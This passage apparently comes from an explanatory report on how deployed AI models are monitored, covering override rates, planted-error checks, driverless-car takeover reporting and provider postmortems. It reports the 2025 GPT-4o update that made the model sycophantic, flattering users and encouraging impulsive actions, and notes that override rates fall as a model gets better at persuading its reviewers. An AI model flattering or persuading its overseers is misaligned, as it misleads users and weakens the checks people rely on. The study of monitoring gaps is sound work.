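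For example, suppose a hospital sees 200 high-risk patients a month. If doctors treat half of them regardless of the model, the monitor receives 100 untreated outcomes a month. If they treat 98%, it receives four, so it needs 25 months to collect as much evidence about this group as it previously collected in one. Throughout that time, the very low override rate would suggest that the doctors were satisfied with the model.

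Feng and colleagues also simulated a change in doctors' habits, as might happen if doctors began to distrust the model and gave more weight to a risk factor missing from its data. This changed which patients went untreated and partly hid the shift in risk, so overriding a failing model can be good for patients but make its failure harder to measure. In the worst case, the habits changed at the same time as the risks, and the monitor's chance of detecting the problem dropped by 30%. Feng and colleagues consider that exact timing unlikely.

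Trust does seem to change in practice. Feng and colleagues cite research on a sepsis warning system in which clinicians' use of the alerts depended on their earlier experience with them. One remedy they mention is to withhold recommendations for some randomly chosen patients, where this is ethical, so that the model's influence on treatment has less effect on those patients' outcomes.

### Measuring the reviewers as well as the model

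An operator could estimate P(override | wrong) directly by planting recommendations that are known to be wrong and counting how many the reviewers reject. Planting recommendations that are known to be right would give P(override | right). The formula for the override rate then yields the model's error rate:

P(wrong) = (override rate − P(override | right)) / (P(override | wrong) − P(override | right))

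In the bank example after the decline, this gives a model error rate of (4.8 − 2) / (30 − 2), or 10%, which is correct. A bank that still assumed its officers caught 60% of errors and rejected 4% of right recommendations would get 1.4% and conclude that the model had improved. With 100 planted errors, the estimated catch rate would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so the estimated model error rate would range from 8% to 15%.

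The planted errors also have to be as hard to spot as real ones. In the pathology trial, most of the AI errors that doctors accepted were on cases they had already got wrong on their own. A bank that planted obvious mistakes would overestimate how many real ones its officers catch. Any bank using this method would also have to intercept each planted recommendation before it affected a customer. The automation-bias experiments used planted errors to study reviewers, and do not show how well such errors would calibrate a live monitor.

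Blind second review removes the model's influence on the reviewer. A second loan officer decides a random sample of applications without seeing the model's recommendations, and the bank compares the decisions with the recommendations. This can expose errors that the first officer accepted. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) found that combining independent human and AI judgements was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, which supports keeping the judgements separate. But blind review cannot catch mistakes that people and the model both make independently. In the pathology trial, it would have helped with the 12 cases in which doctors abandoned a correct diagnosis, but probably with far fewer of the other 81.

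People also disagree with one another. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit in which three urologists applied the same guidelines to the same consultations, but their agreement on which of an AI auditor's flags were meaningful was only slight to fair. A bank would therefore need to know how often two officers disagree with each other before it could interpret their disagreements with a model.

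The raw override rate combines correct and incorrect overrides, which can be separated by recording how each one turned out. A question submitted to the European Banking Authority (EBA) describes one way to do this for credit ratings. Suppose the model predicts that 4% of a group of borrowers will default, officers lower the figure to 2%, and 3% default. The officers were right to lower it but lowered it too much. This check has to wait for loan outcomes and can't cover applicants who were declined.

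Expert reviewers can give a verdict sooner, but an unusual decision is not necessarily a mistake. Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2012), in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, built a model of usual care from the records of heart-surgery patients and used it to flag decisions that departed from that pattern. Experts assessed 222 of these alerts and judged 25% to 66% of them valid, depending on the type of decision and how unusual it was. In the other cases, the clinician had a good reason to differ, or had at least done nothing that warranted an alert.

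Checking only overrides would miss the errors that reviewers accepted, so the sample also has to include cases where reviewers agreed with the model. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend this for systems in which one AI writes clinical notes and another, the judge, grades them. Clinicians who do not know the judge's verdicts would audit a random sample of notes, including some that the judge passed. A CUSUM chart would then track how often the clinicians disagree with the judge.

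As with the judging models described earlier, a rise on the chart would not show whether the judge, the note-writing system or the mix of patients had changed. In one audit that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of possible errors the judge confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

A flat disagreement rate can also hide a serious problem. In one of their constructed examples, a judge disagrees with clinicians on ten of 100 notes, passing five unsafe notes and failing five safe ones. The judge has caught 90% of the unsafe notes if there are 50 of them, but none if there are only five. The disagreement rate is 10% in both cases, so the operator needs to chart missed errors and false alarms separately.

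The charts would also be slow. With the CUSUM settings used earlier, detecting a rise in disagreement from 10% to 20% would take about 530 audited cases, or more than ten weeks if clinicians audit 50 notes a week. Abou Mrad and colleagues say the benefits of their proposed monitoring scheme still need testing.

### Takeovers of test driverless cars

California collected a kind of override rate for driverless cars. During tests, a driver sits in the car and can take control, and the state called each takeover a disengagement. Manufacturers had to report every deactivation of the autonomous mode, whatever the reason.

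The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Final Statement of Reasons* for its new rules says the department dropped disengagement reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The reports included routine and precautionary takeovers, so a company's operating decisions or conservative safety practices could raise its count. For example, a company that told its drivers to take over near every school would report more disengagements than one that let the same software continue, and could look less safe because of its caution.

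The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the new rules on April 28. A test driver's takeover now counts only if it responds to a relevant system failure, which the DMV defines as a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. In terms of the override formula, the state is trying to count only the takeovers that respond to errors.

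The narrower count depends on someone deciding why each takeover happened. If a test driver brakes early because the car seems to be heading for trouble, nobody can observe what the software would have done next. A company could classify the takeover as precautionary and leave it out, although it might have prevented a crash. Broader reporting keeps these takeovers, which may be among the most informative, but also includes more irrelevant ones.

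Takeovers by test drivers also provide no evidence about cars with nobody at the wheel. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains that manufacturers must also report collisions and immobilisations, depending on the permit and whether the vehicle needs a driver. The DMV requires immobilisation reports only for vehicles operating without a driver. These reports cover cases where a car stops and needs human help, even though nobody was aboard to override it.

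## Incident reports and engineers' accounts: what was noticed first

Most people who use a language model have no recommendation to override, but their complaints can carry the same kind of information. A programmer finds out that code from the model does not run even if the supplier's monitors show nothing unusual. In the best-documented recent failures of deployed language models, people noticed a problem before any alarm went off. Most accounts of these failures come from the suppliers.

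### Anthropic's serving faults in 2025

In August and early September 2025, three faults in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models made some answers worse. The dates and effects below come from Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

| Fault | Start | Effect | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts | 4 September |
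| Output corruption | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious syntax errors in code | 2 September |
| Compiler bug | 25 or 26 August | The software sometimes dropped the most probable next token | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) |

Users began to report worse answers in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish these reports from the normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, after the reports became more frequent and persistent. On 29 August, a routine change to how servers share work sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Complaints spiked the same day, but engineers did not immediately connect them with the change. On 9 September, 35 days after the routing error began, Anthropic confirmed it and the compiler bug in a status notice, *Model output quality* (2025).

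The routing error initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, rising to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, had at least one message misrouted. A small share of requests can affect many users because, at 0.8% per message, someone who sends 45 messages has a 30% chance of at least one misrouting. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the follow-ups usually went there too, so one user could be affected repeatedly while a colleague noticed nothing.

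Anthropic gives several reasons why its evaluations missed the problems users saw. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a faulty step does not always spoil the final answer. The evaluations were noisy, and Anthropic relied on them too heavily. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

Because most requests were routed correctly, the routing error would have been hard to detect even with good questions. Suppose an evaluation normally scores 80% and every misrouted answer is wrong, which exaggerates the damage. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the score drops to 79.4%. A test at the 5% significance level would need about 62,000 questions before the fault and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. With 16% misrouted, the score drops to 67%, and about 180 questions in each period are enough. An evaluation that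 does not run on the live servers would miss the error at either rate.

The compiler bug was difficult to reproduce because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the bug could come or go when engineers switched on their debugging tools. It affected a shortcut that the software uses to pick out the most probable tokens before choosing one, which is faster than an exact search. In December 2024, Anthropic found that the most probable token occasionally disappeared when the temperature was zero, and engineers added a workaround. They later traced the disappearance to steps that ran at different numerical precision and could produce different results for which token was most probable. In August 2025, they fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround. The workaround had also been hiding the separate bug in the shortcut, which now returned completely wrong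 results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

A fault like this probably increases variance across repeated runs, so repeating fixed prompts on the live servers might have exposed it. Anthropic does not report trying this. It responded with evaluations that better distinguish working from broken implementations, continuous evaluation on the live systems, and better tools for investigating user feedback. For the output corruption, it added a test for unexpected characters before each deployment. That test needs no labels but still tracks harm closely, because a Thai word in the middle of an English answer is almost always a mistake.

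### Claude Code in 2026

A second group of complaints, in spring 2026, had a different source. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the software around the models, while the models stayed the same.

| Change | In force | What Anthropic's checks showed before release |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly lower intelligence, much shorter waits |
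| Deletion of old reasoning, with a bug | 26 March to 10 April | No problem in code reviews, automated tests or internal use |
| Instruction to write shorter answers | 16 to 20 April | No regressions in several weeks of testing |

Anthropic began to investigate complaints in early March. As in 2025, the complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation, and neither internal use nor evaluations reproduced the problems at first. The changes affected different users at different times, so their combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. Anthropic published its explanation on 23 April, 50 days after the first change.

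Anthropic deliberately reduced the model's reasoning by lowering the default effort from high to medium, because some users had found that the model thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. It announced the change inside the product. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Most users kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible, but Anthropic restored the old default when more customers objected. The evaluations had measured the loss correctly, but Anthropic had misjudged how much users would mind. A drift monitor would have detected the shorter reasoning, but everyone involved already knew about it.

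The deletion bug affected Claude's reasoning, which normally stays in the conversation so that its reasons for earlier edits remain available at each step. To make it cheaper to resume a session after an hour's break, engineers meant to delete the old reasoning once. The software instead deleted it at every turn for the rest of the session, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive and made odd choices of tool. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder for Anthropic's staff to detect. They took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

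The bug also caused cache misses. Suppliers cache recently processed text to avoid processing it again, but the deletions kept changing the conversation, so requests stopped matching the cached text. Anthropic believes this is why some users reported reaching their usage limits sooner than expected. Counting cache misses requires no labels and could in principle have pointed to the fault, although it would not have shown that the answers were worse.

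Anthropic found the harm from the shorter-answers instruction with an evaluation, but only after complaints had led it to look harder. Engineers removed lines of the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. One of many tests may show a drop by chance, but a matching drop in two models makes that less likely. If the drop was 3 percentage points from a usual score of 80%, detecting it reliably would take about 2,900 independent questions with the instruction and 2,900 without it. Output length would have been a misleading signal because the change was meant to shorten answers.

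The outside tests described earlier, which send tiny prompts through a supplier's programming interface (API), would have missed all three changes because none of them affected the API. The tests would also have had trouble detecting the 2025 routing error. When 0.8% of requests were being misrouted, a check of 15 independent queries had only an 11% chance of including a misrouted one.

Anthropic now promises to have more of its staff use the exact version that customers use, to run broad evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's instructions, and to release changes gradually if they might reduce intelligence. It also tested whether its automated code reviewer could have caught the deletion bug. With the relevant code repositories as context, a reviewer based on Opus 4.7 found the bug, but one based on Opus 4.6 did not. The test covered only one bug, which the engineers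 already knew about, and Anthropic does not report how often the reviewer raises false alarms.

### When users liked the worse model

User approval was the most misleading signal in OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on 24 April and finished the next day.

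Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company gave more weight to the favourable results than to the testers' unease, and released the model.

The favourable numbers were not fully independent of the model's training. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards, and it believes the combined changes weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. The user trial also included ratings of this kind among its measures. A model that has learned to win approval tends to score well on such measures, so the trial was poorly suited to revealing sycophancy. The override rate has a similar weakness, since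 it falls when a model gets better at persuading its reviewers.

OpenAI watched early use and feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday, 27 April, that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. This was far quicker than Anthropic's investigations, probably in part because everyone received the same change within two days, so engineers knew which release to suspect. OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block releases over behavioural concerns even when user trials look good.

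### Notices without an explanation

Many incident reports give much less detail. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), a notice about one of its models posted on 27 October 2026 at 15:02 UTC, stated only that the company was investigating a potential issue with three API services. Pingoru's *OpenAI Outage History* (2026), which copies the company's status posts, records that OpenAI applied a mitigation at 15:40 and declared the incident over at 16:20. These updates do not describe the fault, its first sign or any change to monitoring. Status pages also use "degraded performance" for slow or failed responses, so the notice does not establish that the model's answers became worse.

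Two earlier notices were slightly more specific. Pingoru's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026) reports that in May 2026 OpenAI investigated reports of GPT-5.5 performing worse for some users and applied a mitigation after about eight hours, without naming a cause. IsDown's *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026) describes about ten and a half hours in August when another model intermittently gave incomplete, malformed or unexpected answers.

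Status histories are a poor record of degradation. Of the 25 OpenAI incidents that Pingoru lists from 22 October to 14 November 2026, only the notice about GPT-6.1 Sol refers to a model's performance in its title. Most of the others concern errors, delays, or problems with connections or billing, which are much easier to detect than a model that answers promptly but less well.

### Complaints without a fault, and faults without a complaint

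Users also complain when the model has not changed. Suppose a model fails on 10% of tasks and a user gives it ten tasks a day. The chance of four or more failures in one day is 1.3%, so among a million such users, about 13,000 see that many failures on any given day. Many of them could reasonably conclude that the supplier had made the model worse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even if only a tiny share were disappointed, they would produce a steady stream of complaints.

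A small fault adds little to that stream of complaints. Suppose 2% of ordinary sessions and half of disrupted sessions lead to a complaint. A fault that disrupts 0.8% of sessions then raises complaints by 19%, which a product launch or a news story could also do. A fault that disrupts 16% of sessions raises them almost fivefold. Anthropic's experience in 2025 fits this pattern, as reports were ambiguous in early August and spiked at the end of the month. Because the routing error affected so few requests at first, some early complaints may have had nothing to do with it.

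None of Anthropic's three changes was in force between the fix on 10 April 2026 and the new instruction on 16 April. The number of complaints made in that period would indicate how many to expect without a known fault, although some people might have been complaining about earlier experiences. Anthropic did not publish the counts.

Incident reports also leave out waves of complaints that turned out to have no fault behind them, so they can't show what share of such waves reflect a real fault. Inferring from these reports that complaints usually mean a fault would be the prosecutor's fallacy. The reports also omit bad updates that an evaluation stopped before release and faults that nobody noticed. It is therefore only weak evidence that monitors rarely work when users are the first to notice the fault in published cases.

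### How many failures are silent?

Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, tries to count the failures that monitors miss. A system has evaluation blindness towards a failure if all the measurements in use look the same as they would in a healthy system. The blindness is "structural" if no function of the available signals could reveal the failure, as in the earlier proof about concept drift with unchanged inputs. It is "incidental" if a suitable measurement exists but nobody has deployed it, as when Anthropic had no test for foreign characters.

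Bajaj collected 36 public incidents and called a failure silent if no alert fired and people found it through an audit, manual review or complaint.

| Type of failure | Incidents | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and compliance | 13 | 8 |
| Integration with other software | 10 | 4 |
| Evaluation | 5 | 5 |
| Infrastructure | 4 | 0 |
| Model drift | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 36 | 19 (53%) |

The 53% is a rough figure. Bajaj drew the incidents from sources such as court records, regulatory filings and press reports, which favour severe failures. Even if the incidents were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 37% to 68%. All the evaluation failures are silent by definition, and without them the share is 14 of 31, or 45%. One of the sources is the inquiry into the UK Post Office's Horizon system, which was conventional accounting software. In the abstract, Bajaj refers to 50 real-world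 incidents, but 14 of those are synthetic composites, which the 53% excludes.

Bajaj labelled the incidents alone. An outside engineer, who was given definitions of the failure types, then classified 20 of the incidents and agreed with Bajaj on all of them. This agreement therefore supports the failure types in the left-hand column of the table, but not the judgement of which failures were silent.

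Anthropic's routing error, an infrastructure failure under Bajaj's scheme, lasted a month and was discovered through complaints. The misrouted requests still returned answers, so they did not raise the error rate. This contradicts Bajaj's conclusion that ordinary error-rate monitoring is enough to catch infrastructure failures promptly.

Bajaj also describes a case from Pandey's study of AI agents in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while output diversity shrank by a factor of 6.5. Neither an accuracy alarm nor one for rising variance would have gone off. Whether the loss of diversity was harmful depends on whether users needed varied answers.

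*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examines silent failures in a single AI agent system in more detail. The system had 4,286 tests and 827 governance checks, and all of them passed during most of the incidents. The most productive way to detect failures was for a person to look at the product as a user would. The paper acknowledges that this comparison with the tests is partly circular, because it collected failures that the tests had missed. The developers also had a language model criticise the previous day's outputs. It found real regressions, including a fabrication, but a flaw in how it sampled the outputs once led it to report a cut-off answer that did not exist.

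### What engineers do with drift alerts

Engineers who run models complain about alerts too. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review from November, describes poorly calibrated monitors that raise many drift alarms but give little guidance on what the alarms mean for the product. Engineers lose trust in monitors that repeatedly send alerts requiring no action, and some teams ignore the monitors or switch them off. Engineers who do investigate may struggle to tell a broken data feed from a real change in the population or a model that has become worse.

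How often do engineers ignore drift alerts? Nobody appears to have published a measured share, so there is no counterpart to the 95% override rate for drug alerts in the two Saudi hospitals. The evidence consists mostly of what engineers told researchers:

| Study | People | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews published in 2022 | 18 machine-learning engineers | How engineers deploy models and keep them working |
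| Global survey, recounted in a 2025 paper | 188 practitioners | Most deployed models had no monitoring, and the rest mainly had monitoring of inputs |
| Interviews, recounted in the same paper | 13 practitioners | They wanted meaningful alerts without mental overload |
| Survey published in 2025 | 91 practitioners in 11 countries | Views on monitoring across many industries |

The 2025 survey is *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, which also describes the survey of 188 people and the 13 interviews. If most models have no monitoring, degradation may most often be missed because nobody is checking for it, and better detectors would not fix that.

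The 18 interviews come from *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2022). Some of the complaints about false alarms described earlier come from *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, which also reports 18 interviews by the same group. The two papers appear to describe the same people, so they should count as one study. Both predate most products built on language models.

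For those products, *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) looks at small teams and self-employed developers who have no dedicated evaluation staff and rely on informal practices and workarounds. It also cites an older study of people who evaluate text-generating systems, based on 18 interviews and a survey of 61. In that study, 77% ran evaluations mainly to report results in academic papers, not to guide deployment decisions.

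Researchers have worked more on detecting drift than on showing whether it matters. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), another review from November, finds that statistical tests for drift are plentiful. Its list of open problems includes separating real shifts from seasonal patterns and noise, merging alerts that come from one failure, and linking a detected shift to its effect on the model and the business. A team could start on the last problem by recording what it found after each alert, including the alerts it dismissed, and by checking a random sample of weeks without alerts in the same way.
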